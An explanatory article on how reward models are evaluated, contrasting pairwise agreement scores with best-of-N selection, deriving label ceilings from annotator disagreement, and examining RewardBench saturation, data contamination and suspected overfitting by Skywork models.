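# Reward models as graders: what agreement with human preferences shows about their ability to select outputs

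## Reward models, preference pairs and best-of-N selection

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a score meant to reflect how good the answer is. Companies that build language models train them to write answers that get higher scores. After training, they also use the reward model as a filter. The language model writes several answers to one prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the answer with the highest score. Before relying on a reward model, researchers usually check how often it agrees with people about which of two answers is better. This check is easy to run and understand, but agreeing with people about pairs is a different task from finding the best answer in a group, as a small invented example shows.

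### One prompt, four answers

The prompt is "Why does ice float on water?" A language model writes four answers, a panel of teachers rates each one from 0 to 1, and a reward model scores the same four without access to the ratings.

| Answer | Teachers' rating | Reward model's score |
|---|---|---|
| A: correct and clear | 0.90 | 2.1 |
| B: correct, but long and vague | 0.60 | 2.4 |
| C: one real mistake | 0.50 | 0.3 |
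| D: muddled throughout | 0.40 | −1.0 |

Four answers make six pairs. The reward model's scores and the teachers' ratings both put A and B above C and D, and C above D. They disagree only over A and B. So the agreement score, the share of pairs on which the reward model scores the better answer higher, is five out of six, or 83%.

Using the same scores to pick one answer gives B, which has a rating of 0.60. The average rating of all four answers is also 0.60, so the reward model did no better than a random choice would on average, even though it got 83% of the pairs right.

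### Where preference pairs come from

A preference pair is two answers to one prompt, with a label saying which is better. Reward models learn from large collections of these pairs, and researchers hold some back for testing. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models, describes what became the standard recipe. The researchers hired about 40 contractors, who ranked four to nine answers to each prompt. Ranking K answers yields K(K−1)/2 pairs, so four answers give six pairs and nine give 36. Because each answer appears in K−1 pairs, the reward model overfitted after a single pass through the data when the researchers shuffled all the pairs together, so they put all the pairs from one prompt in the same training step.

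Lambert's lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, from his course on training with human feedback, describes several other ways to collect pairs. ChatGPT has shown users two answers side by side. Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing language models, lets visitors declare a tie. Anthropic's early work on its Claude models used an eight-point scale with no midpoint, which forces the labeller to favour one answer. Some pairs don't need a human labeller. A correct solution to a maths problem can be preferred to an incorrect one, and if the prompt demands an answer in lowercase, simple code can check which answer complied.

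Whatever the interface, most developers discard the strength of the preference and keep only a "chosen" answer and a "rejected" one. The label on A against B then looks the same as the label on A against D, although the teachers saw a much bigger gap between A and D. The labels also contain a good deal of human inconsistency, which further limits how high the agreement score can be.

### From pairs to scores: the Bradley–Terry model

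To turn wins and losses into scores, nearly everyone uses a formula much older than language models. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, credit Zermelo with introducing it in 1929 and Bradley and Terry with formalising it in 1952. Zermelo wrote of "playing strengths": each player has a positive strength, and the chance that player i beats player j is i's strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. Taking the logarithm of the strength as the player's score r gives the form in use today:

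P(y₁ beats y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here x is the prompt and y₁ and y₂ are the two answers, which take the place of the players. A reward model uses one neural network to compute every score from the text of the prompt and the answer, whereas a tournament statistician estimates a separate number for each player. The reward model can therefore score answers that nobody has compared. Ouyang and colleagues built theirs from a language model by removing the final layer, which produces words, and training the rest to output a single number.

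In the ice example, B's score exceeds A's by 0.3, and σ(0.3) is about 0.57. The model thus predicts that people will choose B over A 57% of the time. For A against D the difference is 3.1, and the prediction is 96%. Fitting the model means adjusting the network to make the observed choices as probable as possible, which comes to the same thing as minimising the average of

loss = −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected))

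If the labeller chose A over B, that pair has a loss of 0.85, while a pair in which the labeller chose A over D has a loss of only 0.04. Training on these two pairs therefore mainly raises A's score relative to B's.

Giving each answer a single score limits the preferences a reward model can represent. Four answers have six pairwise probabilities, but the Bradley–Terry model has only three free parameters to produce them (n−1 for n answers, as Fang and colleagues point out). If people on the whole prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, no set of scores can reproduce their choices.

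### The absolute score has no fixed meaning

The four scores in the table have three free quantities, not four, because the formula contains only the difference between two scores. Adding 10 to all four scores changes neither the predicted probabilities nor the loss.

The added amount can even vary from prompt to prompt. Take any function f that depends on the prompt alone, and define a new reward model r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + f(x). For two answers to the same prompt,

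r′(x, y₁) − r′(x, y₂) = r(x, y₁) + f(x) − r(x, y₂) − f(x) = r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)

so r and r′ fit any set of preference pairs equally well. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, call two such reward models equivalent, and describe the ambiguity as a well-known property of this family of models. Ouyang and colleagues dealt with it by convention: before using their reward model in training, they shifted its scores so that answers written by their contractors averaged zero.

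A reward model's raw score means little on its own. Interconnects' *A case study in reproducibility of evaluation with RewardBench* reports average scores for several reward models on the same 985 test prompts. One strong model gave the chosen answers an average of 4.2 and the rejected answers 1.6. An older model from the OpenAssistant project gave them 1.0 and 0.2. On average, rejected answers therefore scored higher under the first model than chosen answers did under the second.

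Even within a single reward model, scores can be compared across prompts only with caution. *ResponseRank* (2025) argues that score comparisons are meaningful only between items connected by similar training comparisons. If the data compare poems only with poems and proofs only with proofs, they don't determine whether a poem with a score of 3 is better than a proof with a score of 2. The classical theory of when scores are recoverable doesn't resolve this either, because, as *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) explains, it does not apply directly when one network has to score every prompt and answer. The network will place the poem and the proof on a common scale, but the loss contains no term that would make the placement correct.

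None of this affects the choice among answers to one prompt, because they all have the same f(x). It does matter to anyone who reads the score as a grade or rejects every answer below a fixed cutoff.

### Judges that rate and judges that compare

The scorer described so far is a network trained to output a continuous number, so exact ties are rare. Many developers instead prompt a general-purpose language model, called a judge, to do the scoring.

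A judge can rate one answer at a time, for instance from 0 to 100. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, found that GPT-5 used only about 20 distinct values on this scale, which leaves many answers tied. A judge can also read two answers together and name the better one. This avoids most ties but gives no score, so picking from a group takes many comparisons and a rule for combining them. Comparing every pair takes six calls to the judge for four answers and 120 for 16, while rating takes one call per answer.

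Published results can mix scores from rating single answers with scores from picking the best of several. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, tested judges both ways, with four answers to pick from, and reported the better result for each. That's a fair way to show what a judge can do, but a developer who uses the same judge in the other format may get worse results.

### Agreement score, best-of-N selection, reference label, recovery

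The agreement score, which papers usually call accuracy, is

agreement score = (number of pairs with r(x, chosen) > r(x, rejected)) / (number of pairs)

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives a version that also covers ties. It counts a pair as correct when the score difference and the true quality difference have the same sign (positive, negative or zero). Both definitions consider only the order of the scores, so a reward model that separates A from D by 3.1 points gets the same credit as one that separates them by 0.001. Very small gaps make the measurement fragile, because computers do not reproduce a network's output exactly. In the tests by Interconnects, changing only the number of answers processed at once moved the strong model's agreement score from 76.4% to 77.6%, and the article puts the unavoidable error on most such results at 1–3%.

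Best-of-N selection means sampling N answers to a prompt and returning the one with the highest score:

pick(x) = the answer yᵢ, among y₁ … y_N, with the largest r(x, yᵢ)

If several answers share the top score, the usual convention is to choose among them at random.

Checking whether the selected output is good requires a reference label O(x, y), an independent measure of each candidate's quality. In the ice example, the teachers' ratings were the reference labels. Landesberg uses stored quality scores between 0 and 1 for chat prompts, correctness of the final answer for maths problems, and another language model's ratings in some smaller tests. These labels are not equally trustworthy, and Landesberg concedes that the stored scores are only a stand-in for true quality.

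Recovery then measures how much of the available improvement the reward model captured:

recovery = (average O of the picks − average O of random picks) / (average O of the best answers − average O of random picks)

A recovery of 0% means the picks are no better than chance, and 100% means the best answer is picked every time. In the ice example, the pick is rated 0.60, a random pick averages 0.60 and the best answer is rated 0.90, so recovery is (0.60 − 0.60) / (0.90 − 0.60) = 0%. For many prompts, each of the three ratings is averaged across prompts before dividing, which gives more weight to prompts whose answers differ a lot in rating. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) use a measure of the same form in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* and call it the "normalised drop ratio".

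Reward models with the same agreement score of five out of six can have very different recoveries. If B had been nearly as good as A, at 0.85, with C at 0.40 and D at 0.25, the average would still be 0.60, and picking B would recover 0.25 / 0.30, or 83%. If the one wrong pair had been C and D, the reward model would have picked A, and recovery would have been 100%. Recovery can also be negative. Landesberg gives the example of four answers to a prompt with quality 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68, which average about 0.74. A reward model that swapped only the top two would pick the 0.70 answer, for a recovery of −27%.

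### How the test differs from the use

The usual test gives a reward model two answers to compare, while best-of-N selection requires it to score the best answer above many others. Random guessing gets half of all pairs right but finds the best of four answers only a quarter of the time, and the best of 16 about 6% of the time. Malik and colleagues moved their benchmark partway towards best-of-N selection by giving most prompts one right answer and three wrong ones.

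Test sets also tend to mix answers from many language models (20 in the case of Malik and colleagues), whereas a developer who samples N answers normally draws them all from one model, and they resemble each other. Mixed sets can contain easy pairs. On 5,000 chat prompts, Landesberg's GPT-5 judge ordered 67.6% of pairs correctly, excluding ties, when all the candidates were reasonable attempts. Adding one deliberately unhelpful answer per prompt raised the same judge's accuracy on the same prompts to 88.2%. In a pilot with four answers from a single model, the judge found the best one 27.4% of the time, barely above chance, but the pilot had only 24 prompts, too few to support a firm conclusion.

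Razin and colleagues warn that agreement scores measured on other models' answers may mislead, but Wen and colleagues found no consistent benefit from testing on answers from the model in use. They trained ten reward models on data with different shares of the labels flipped, took each in turn as the reference, and checked how well the agreement score predicted the others' results in best-of-N selection. The rank correlation was 0.75 with test answers from a mix of models and 0.64 with answers from the model being sampled. The design may explain part of this, because a reward model trained on noisier labels is probably worse at judging answers from any model, so any test set would expose it. The two findings are still compatible, since easy pairs can inflate every reward model's agreement score without changing their ranking much.

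Finally, the agreement score is an average over pairs, while selection uses only the top-ranked answer. Among N answers to one prompt, N−1 of the N(N−1)/2 pairs involve the best answer. This share, 2/N, is half when N is 4 and one in eight when N is 16. A reward model could therefore rank the best of 16 answers last, order the other 15 perfectly, and still have an agreement score of 87.5% on that prompt.

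## How human disagreement limits the agreement score

The calculations so far assumed that every label is correct. But two people who label the same preference pair often choose different answers, and a reward model can't agree with both. Even a reward model that always scored the better answer higher would disagree with some of the labels on such pairs. The label ceiling is the highest expected agreement score that any reward model can reach on a given set of labels. For ordinary chat answers, it is well below 100%.

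### What wrong labels do to a score

Suppose that every pair has a truly better answer, and that the label picks it out with probability q. Let a be the reward model's true accuracy, meaning the share of pairs on which it scores the truly better answer higher. The reward model agrees with the label if both are right, which has probability aq, or if both are wrong, which has probability (1 − a)(1 − q). Adding the two gives

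agreement score = aq + (1 − a)(1 − q) = (1 − q) + a(2q − 1)

A perfect reward model (a = 1) scores q, the share of labels that are correct, and one that picks at random (a = ½) scores 50% regardless of label quality. Between the two, each extra point of true accuracy adds only 2q − 1 points to the score.

With q = 0.84, that factor is 0.68. A reward model with a true accuracy of 90% scores 0.16 + 0.90 × 0.68, or about 77%, and one with a true accuracy of 95% scores about 81%. The second model makes half as many mistakes but scores only 3.4 points higher. If both models grade the same pairs, telling them apart at a given level of statistical confidence takes a little over twice as many pairs as it would with perfect labels (roughly 1/0.68² times as many).

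By the same arithmetic, a reward model that is right nine times out of ten can score 77%, which is a reason not to dismiss modest scores. As long as q is above ½, the better of two reward models still has the higher expected score. All of this assumes that the reward model's mistakes are unrelated to the mistakes in the labels, which may not be true if the model learned from the same people who labelled the test.

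### From annotator agreement to a label ceiling

Nobody can observe q directly, because that would require knowing the truly better answer. Researchers can, however, give the same pair to two annotators (the usual word for people who label data) and record how often they choose the same answer. Call this rate k. It doesn't fix the label ceiling, but it confines it to a range:

k ≤ label ceiling ≤ (1 + √(2k − 1)) / 2

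For the proof, let each pair have its own value of q, now meaning the probability that an annotator picks the answer most annotators favour. Write d = 2q − 1, so that d is 0 for a coin-flip and 1 for a pair on which everyone agrees. Two annotators who decide independently make the same choice with probability

q² + (1 − q)² = ½ + ½d²

Averaged over all pairs, this is k, so the average of d² is 2k − 1. The best strategy for matching a single annotator's label is to always pick the majority's favourite. This succeeds with probability q, which equals ½ + ½d, so the label ceiling is ½ plus half the average of d.

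Because d lies between 0 and 1, d² is never larger than d. The average of d is therefore at least the average of d², which is 2k − 1, so the ceiling is at least ½ + ½(2k − 1) = k. The ceiling equals k only when every d is 0 or 1, meaning that people either split evenly or all agree on each pair. The square of an average never exceeds the average of the squares, so the average of d is at most √(2k − 1) and the ceiling is at most ½ + ½√(2k − 1). The ceiling reaches this upper limit only when every pair is equally noisy.

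If two annotators agree 73% of the time, the ceiling on a reward model's agreement score is between 73% and 84%, depending on how the disagreement is spread across pairs. The ceiling is 84% if every label has the same 84% chance of matching the majority view, since two annotators then agree about 73% of the time (0.84² + 0.16²). It is 73% if 46% of pairs are clear and annotators split evenly on the other 54%, because both a second annotator and a perfect reward model would match the first annotator on all of the clear pairs and half of the others. Real data probably lie somewhere between. For example, if annotators side with the majority 95% of the time on half the pairs and 65% of the time on the rest, they agree with each other 72.5% of the time and the ceiling is 80%.

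Extra labels narrow the range slowly. A third annotator doesn't narrow it at all, because the share of pairs on which all three agree depends only on k, the rate at which two annotators agree. With four annotators per pair, all four would agree on about 50% of pairs in the test set where every pair is equally noisy, and on about 53% in the mixture of clear pairs and coin-flips. Telling the two apart would take around a thousand pairs.

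### How often annotators agree

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, had contractors at OpenAI compare short summaries of Reddit posts. The researchers trained the contractors, answered their questions in a shared chat room and dismissed the weakest performers, but the contractors agreed with each other only 72% of the time. The researchers agreed among themselves about as often, at 73% (±4), and about 95% of the time on comparisons they had discussed with each other. Lack of effort therefore can't explain most of the disagreement.

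Agreement also depended on which summaries people were comparing. Annotators agreed with each other about 71% of the time on pairs sampled from OpenAI's larger supervised model, but only about 60% of the time, with a wide margin of error, on pairs from the model after training on human feedback. On those latter pairs, the larger reward model matched an annotator's choice 62% of the time. The ceiling that human disagreement puts on the agreement score therefore varies with the pairs being compared. It can be especially low for answers from one well-trained model, which are the kind best-of-N selection has to choose between.

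For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues found that the annotators who produced the training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, while a separate group hired without a screening test agreed 77.3% of the time. The reward models matched the training annotators' choices 72.4% of the time. If these figures come from comparable pairs of outputs, they can be interpreted in two very different ways. If annotators are equally likely to make a mistake on every pair, a perfect reward model would match their choices about 84% of the time, and the actual reward models picked the better output about 83% of the time, which leaves plenty of room for improvement. If annotators instead all agree on some pairs and choose at random on the rest, even a perfect model would match their choices only 72.6% of the time, and the reward models had essentially reached that limit.

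Anthropic took a looser approach in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), letting crowdworkers use their own intuitions about what was helpful and not filtering them by agreement. The researchers later found that their own choices matched the crowdworkers' about 63% of the time, which they called poor agreement. The formula for the ceiling doesn't apply to this figure, because the two groups may have wanted different things.

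The question annotators are asked can cause them to disagree. *Safe RLHF* (2023) reported 61.65% agreement when crowdworkers gave one overall preference, and higher rates when they judged helpfulness and safety separately. Students who labelled pairs for *RMB* (2024), a benchmark for reward models, agreed much more often about harmlessness than about helpfulness.

Human judgments are also inconsistent in newer datasets. Annotators for *LegalRewardBench* (2026), which contains 1,331 pairs of answers to legal queries, had a scoring guide, and a double-blind recheck of 5% of the pairs found agreement of around 80%. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how assistants use stored information about a user, ten people judged the same pairs again three days later and made the same choice 68.0% of the time. This figure is rough because it comes from only 75 comparisons, but it suggests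 that much of the noise comes from individuals changing their own answers.

| Source | Who made the two choices | Agreement | Label ceiling from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues | Contractors, summaries | 72% | 72–83% |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Annotators of the training data | 72.6% | 73–84% |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Separate, unscreened group | 77.3% | 77–87% |
| *Safe RLHF* | Crowdworkers, overall preference | 61.65% | 62–74% |
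| *Safe RLHF* | Crowdworkers, helpfulness only | 69.00% | 69–81% |
| *Safe RLHF* | Crowdworkers, safety only | 66.53% | 67–79% |
| *RMB* | Students, helpfulness | 70% | 70–82% |
| *RMB* | Students, harmlessness | 86% | 86–92% |
| *LegalRewardBench* | Annotators, legal answers | about 80% | 80–89% |
| *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* | Same person, three days apart | 68.0% | 68–80% |

The ranges in the last column assume that each rate measures agreement between two independent choices and that each test label is one person's choice. The ranges are approximate because papers calculate agreement differently.

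### Strong and slight preferences

In *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on a family of openly released language models, annotators had to choose one of two answers and say how much better it was. Meta trained one reward model for safety and another for helpfulness, and reported each model's agreement score separately for each strength of preference.

| Annotator's rating of the chosen answer | Safety reward model on safety pairs | Helpfulness reward model on helpfulness pairs |
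|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 94.3% | 80.7% |
| Better | 76.3% | 67.5% |
| Slightly better | 65.7% | 60.9% |
| Negligibly better, or unsure | 55.3% | 54.7% |
| All pairs | 64.5% | 63.2% |

The overall score of 64.5% combines near-perfect agreement on the clearest safety pairs with agreement barely above chance on the closest ones. Both overall scores are lower than the simple average of the four rows above them, so weaker preferences must make up a large part of the test sets.

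The scores alone can't show whether agreement falls on close pairs because the labels are nearly random or because the reward models miss small differences. *Llama 2* reports that annotators also agreed less often on similar pairs than on distinct ones, so the labels explain at least part of the decline. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people repeated 73.9% of the choices they had first marked "much better" and 58.6% of those marked "slightly better", though with so few comparisons the gap could be due to chance. A larger audit of the HelpSteer3 dataset, in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), set aside one annotator's judgment at a time and kept the pairs on which all the others agreed. The omitted annotator agreed with them 3.65 percentage points more often when the others' preferences were strong than when they were weak. Noise in real labels therefore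 varies from pair to pair, which puts the true ceiling below the upper end of the range.

One remedy is to test only on strong preferences, as *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* does. This raises the highest agreement score a reward model can reach, but it removes most of the close pairs, where the two answers are similar in quality. *Llama 2* argues that accuracy on distinct pairs matters most for improving the language model, and mistakes on close pairs usually do less harm. But a developer whose language model rarely writes a bad answer needs the reward model mainly for the close pairs that this test leaves out.

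Noisy labels are more useful in training than in testing. Stiennon and colleagues found that leaving low-confidence labels out of the training data made their reward models less accurate. But they still used only high-confidence labels when choosing between reward models.

### Mistakes and differences of taste

So far, a label that differs from the majority has counted as noise. Some of these labels are mistakes, such as when an annotator overlooks a false claim, but others accurately report what the annotator prefers. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) tried to find out how common each is, using two datasets with several annotators per pair. They counted preferences as diverging if annotators favoured different answers and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. This was true of 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2.

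The researchers then read samples of these pairs and assigned causes, often several to one pair. Length was the most common, cited in 38% of the MultiPref sample and 44% of the HelpSteer2 sample. For example, when the prompt was a question about gold and silver necklaces, some people wanted a quick reply and others wanted a list of considerations. Formatting and ambiguous prompts were also common causes. Errors in the answers, which annotators may miss or weigh differently, were cited in 14% and 24% of the samples, respectively. Zhang and colleagues attribute more than 75% of disagreements at least partly to style, level of detail or underspecified prompts. The exact shares are somewhat uncertain because they are based on 50 pairs per dataset, and the three researchers who classified the pairs agreed only moderately.

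Collecting more labels per comparison corrects mistakes but doesn't settle differences of taste. If each annotator has an independent 16% chance of making a mistake, the majority of three annotators is right 93% of the time, up from 84% for one. When Stiennon and colleagues combined three labels per comparison, agreement with the researchers also rose, from 72% to 77%. But if people are evenly divided between two outputs, the majority of three annotators is still equally likely to favor either one.

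Suppose that 60% of users prefer the short necklace answer and 40% the long one. The majority of three annotators will favour the short answer 65% of the time, and the majority of 101 will favour it about 98% of the time. Adding annotators makes the label look almost certain, even though 40% of users still prefer the long answer. A reward model that scores the short answer higher gets full credit, and the test set does not record the split. Developers sometimes remove contested pairs. The standard release of HelpSteer2 leaves out pairs with high disagreement, and *Omni-Reward* (2025), a benchmark that covers other media as well as text, dropped 15% of its samples because annotators could not agree.

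In principle, a Bradley–Terry reward model can represent a split in opinion by giving the two answers similar scores, which predicts a vote near 50%. Bai and colleagues found that these predictions were accurate on average for helpfulness. When their reward model predicted that people would choose an answer 70% of the time, people did so about 70% of the time. But this average can mix pairs that divide people with pairs on which people agree and the reward model is uncertain. Zhang and colleagues tested whether score gaps could distinguish these two kinds of pair, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. An ordinary reward model trained on MultiPref's majority labels got 0.46, while a version that predicted both an average and a spread for each answer's score got 0.62. Their agreement scores, 66.3% and 66.4%, would not have revealed this difference.

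Developers can also keep the votes instead of replacing them with a majority label. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) does this with MultiPref, HelpSteer2 and two other datasets, so a three-to-one vote can become a training label of 0.75. This preserves the disagreement, but best-of-N selection still gives every user the same answer unless the reward model has information about the user.

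### Scores above the ceiling

A reward model can agree with human annotators more often than they agree with each other, and this does not necessarily indicate an error. In one comparison by Stiennon and colleagues, their larger reward model matched an annotator's choice 70.8% of the time, while annotators matched each other 68.6% of the time. The difference is within the margin of error, but a larger one would also have been possible. Comparing two annotators includes noise from both, whereas a reward model can learn the majority view. If annotators agree with each other 68.6% of the time, a model could match an individual annotator's choice up to about 80% of the time. Similarly, an automatic method in *HREF* (2024), an instruction-following benchmark, reached 67.4% agreement with people, compared with 67.0% for the human annotators.

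The simplest explanation for scores above the upper end of the range is that researchers estimated the ceiling from too few pairs. For example, the 5% recheck in *LegalRewardBench* covered fewer than 70 pairs, so its agreement rate could easily be off by five points.

The reward model may also have learned its annotators' habits. Suppose that a careful expert would endorse 84% of the labels, and that the other 16% all come from a habit of favouring the longer answer. A reward model trained on the same annotators' choices could pick up the habit and score 100%, though its true accuracy would be 84%. A reward model that always agreed with the expert would score 84%. The test would rank the less accurate model higher, which can't happen in expectation when label errors are random.

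There is some evidence that annotators' habits affect the agreement score. Bai and colleagues told crowdworkers that "lying isn't helpful", but they often preferred answers containing web links that did not work. A reward model that marked down dead links would have had a lower agreement score. Ouyang and colleagues split their annotators into five groups and repeatedly trained reward models on four of them. The agreement score was 72.4% for annotators whose labels were used in training and 69.6% for those in the group left out. The drop of about three points is modest, but it suggests that the score depends partly on whose preferences the reward model was trained on.

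A reward model might learn to predict individual people's choices. At Anthropic, crowdworkers both wrote the prompts and chose between the answers, and at one stage about 20 of them produced about 80% of the data. A prompt's style could in principle reveal who was choosing, which would let the model predict that person's choices even on pairs that divide everyone else. When a choice is purely random, though, the model can reliably beat chance only by having seen the label. A very high score on noisy data can therefore be a sign of leaked test data, which also affects benchmark rankings.

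### Labels based on correctness

Researchers can avoid most of this noise by using questions with checkable answers. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) did this for part of the PPE benchmark in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*. They took questions in maths, science, coding, general knowledge and instruction-following, sampled 32 answers to each from a single language model, and used existing tests to mark every answer right or wrong. Each preference pair contained one right and one wrong answer. Some noise remains, because a language model can reason nonsensically and still guess the right option in a multiple-choice question. Partly for this reason, they discarded most questions that the language model got right less than 10% of the time.

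With q close to 1, a low score is mostly due to the reward model's own errors. The best reward model in the 2024 results averaged 69% across the five subjects, with 79% on maths problems and 59% on hard science questions. Those figures are similar to the ones from *Llama 2*, but there is far less doubt about their cause. Correctness labels also expose some annotator habits, such as favouring longer answers. A baseline that did only this averaged 46%, which is worse than guessing, and scored 31% on code.

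However, these labels cover only part of what people want from an answer. Ouyang and colleagues found that open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57% of the requests in their data, while classification and question-answering, which are easier to check automatically, made up about 18%. Even for checkable questions, the labels do not rank one correct answer above another, so the test does not measure length, clarity or tone.

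In the ice example, if a checker marks A and B as correct and C and D as wrong, four pairs remain. The reward model orders all four correctly, so its agreement score rises from 83% to 100%. But it still picks the long, vague answer B over the clear answer A, and its recovery measured against the teachers' ratings is still 0%.

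## How preference benchmarks saturate and what harder ones measure

Reliable labels raise the highest score a reward model can reach, but once the best reward models all score close to that limit, the benchmark can't show which of them is better. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel et al., 2026) calls a benchmark saturated when its top models are statistically indistinguishable and their scores are near the practical maximum. If the scores are close together but well short of the maximum, the paper calls the benchmark stagnated, because a new kind of model might still pull ahead.

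They measured how tightly the top scores cluster on 60 benchmarks for language models. With s₁ and s₅ as the best and fifth-best scores and n as the number of test questions, their index is

index = exp(−R²), where R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE and SE² = (s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / √n

R compares the gap between first and fifth place with the gap that chance could produce. The index is 1 when the first- and fifth-place scores are equal and approaches 0 as they move apart. The standard formula for the error divides by n, but Akhtar and colleagues divide by √n so that a few very large test sets don't look unsaturated merely because of their size. They found an index of at least 0.7, which they class as high saturation, on 29 of the 60 benchmarks. Older benchmarks and those with fewer questions tended to have higher values, although the trend with age was not statistically significant on its own. Benchmarks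 with private test questions were no less saturated than public ones, but only four were private.

### RewardBench from 2024 to 2025

*RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) was the first general benchmark for reward models. Until then, researchers had mostly reused test data from earlier training projects. Annotators disagreed so often on that data that Lambert and colleagues put the highest achievable accuracy at 60–70%. *RewardBench* instead uses 2,985 pairs of answers, each with a definite reason to prefer one, such as a bug in the other, so a good reward model could in principle get every pair right.

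The table compares ArmoRM, the best model in a mid-2024 version of the paper, with the leader in October 2024, a 27-billion-parameter model from the company Skywork. The October scores come from *Skywork-Reward* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024).

| Category | Pairs | Typical pair | ArmoRM | Skywork |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 358 | Strong model's answer against a weak model's | 96.9% | 95.8% |
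| Chat Hard | 456 | Good answer against one that looks good but misses the request | 76.8% | 91.4% |
| Safety | 740 | Refusal against a harmful answer, or the reverse for harmless prompts | 92.2% | 92.0% |
| Reasoning | 1,431 | Correct maths or code against a flawed version | 97.3% | 96.1% |
| Average of the four | 2,985 | | 90.8% | 93.8% |

Lambert and colleagues scored ArmoRM at 89.0% overall, counting the older, noisier test sets at half weight. Liu and colleagues left those sets out, which raised the same model's score by almost two points. So only about three of the five points between 89% and 94% reflect a better reward model.

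RewardBench scores kept rising, and some exceed the 94% that *Discretizing Reward Models* (Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives as the top agreement score. Liu and colleagues reported 96.8% for a model they did not release, saying they couldn't tell whether it had improved or had overfitted to the benchmark. *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead* (Wang, 2025) reports that a later Skywork model reached 97.8% in July 2025, up from a previous best of 95.1%.

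A score of 97.8% leaves little room for improvement, so RewardBench meets the second condition for saturation, but it is less clear whether it meets the first. Sampling error on the four-category average is about half a point for a model scoring 94%, which makes three of the October 2024 scores (92.7%, 92.5% and 92.2%) indistinguishable. The jump from 95.1% to 97.8% is too big to be chance, but whether it means that the newer model is better depends on how Skywork achieved it.

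### Easy pairs and targeted training

Much of RewardBench was easy from the start. One Chat subset compares answers from GPT-4 Turbo with answers from Alpaca 7B, a far weaker model, and another compares answers rated 10 out of 10 with answers rated 1. Lambert and colleagues note that even small reward models got some subsets completely right. Almost two-thirds of the points ArmoRM lost were in the Chat Hard category.

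All of Skywork's lead over ArmoRM came from that category too, since Skywork scored slightly lower on the other three (see table). Chat Hard has only 456 pairs, most of them from LLMBar, a set of examples designed to fool judges with polished answers that don't follow the instruction.

Training data had a large effect on scores in this category. Liu and colleagues trained a base model on an existing collection of 700,000 pairs, and it scored 71.7% on Chat Hard. The same base model scored 91.4% when trained instead on their own collection of about 80,000 pairs. Their collection included 8,504 pairs from OffsetBias, a dataset whose rejected answers look well written but contain specific errors. Training a reward model to notice such errors is legitimate, but once developers know which weakness a benchmark exposes, they can fix it and gain many points without improving much elsewhere.

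### When training data overlaps the test

Skywork's training data was also contaminated. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), defines contamination as the deliberate or accidental use of evaluation data in training. Researchers usually check for it by searching the training data for runs of words that also appear in the test.

Lambert, RewardBench's lead author, documented the benchmark's overlap with Skywork's data on GitHub in *MagPie RewardBench Contamination (found through SkyWorks Preferences)*. The overlap came from Magpie Ultra, a synthetic dataset that Skywork had mixed into its own. Researchers create Magpie data by giving a language model an empty chat template, which the model fills in with a user's question. Some of the questions Llama 3.1 405B wrote this way matched RewardBench prompts. Lambert thought Meta had probably trained Llama on some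 of those prompts, many of which RewardBench had taken from older public datasets. Test prompts could therefore reach Skywork's training data without anyone copying them from RewardBench.

The search found matches for 673 of RewardBench's 2,985 prompts, or 23%. It counted any shared run of seven or more words, so some matches may be just stock phrases. It also compared only prompts, and a reward model gains much less from having seen a test prompt with different answers than from having seen the test answers and the label.

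Most of the matches were in categories that could explain little of Skywork's lead. Lambert's subset counts add up to 530 matches in maths and code, where ArmoRM already scored 97.3%, and only 41 in Chat Hard. Liu and colleagues removed the matching pairs that came from Magpie Ultra and retrained their models. The larger model's score rose from 93.8% to 94.3% and the smaller one's from 92.5% to 93.1%. They suggest the preferences in the removed pairs may have differed from RewardBench's, but changes this small could be chance. The cleaned data still matched 460 RewardBench prompts, mostly in scattered places, and removing those as well made almost no difference.

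There is no sign that the overlap inflated the scores, and such overlap was common. Liu and colleagues found matches for 800 RewardBench prompts in the collection of 700,000 pairs, which many other developers had used, and for 381 in Nectar, another popular dataset.

The case for overfitting is stronger for the July 2025 model. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes a series of reward models trained on 26 million curated pairs and an experimental version trained on about 40 million. The experimental version set the record of 97.8% on RewardBench. According to Wang, the lead author of the HelpSteer2 dataset, it also beat every other model on all the benchmarks Skywork tried. Wang found this suspicious, partly because Skywork had not released the data.

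Wang looked for indirect evidence in JudgeBench, a benchmark of difficult questions with checkable answers. Some of its prompts end with an instruction to repeat the chosen letter five times, as in "KKKKK". He deleted this instruction and the repeated letters, which don't affect which answer is correct, and ran five Skywork models on the edited questions. The 40-million-pair model's score fell from 80.5% to 66.9%, and the other four models' scores fell by between 4.6 and 5.9 points.

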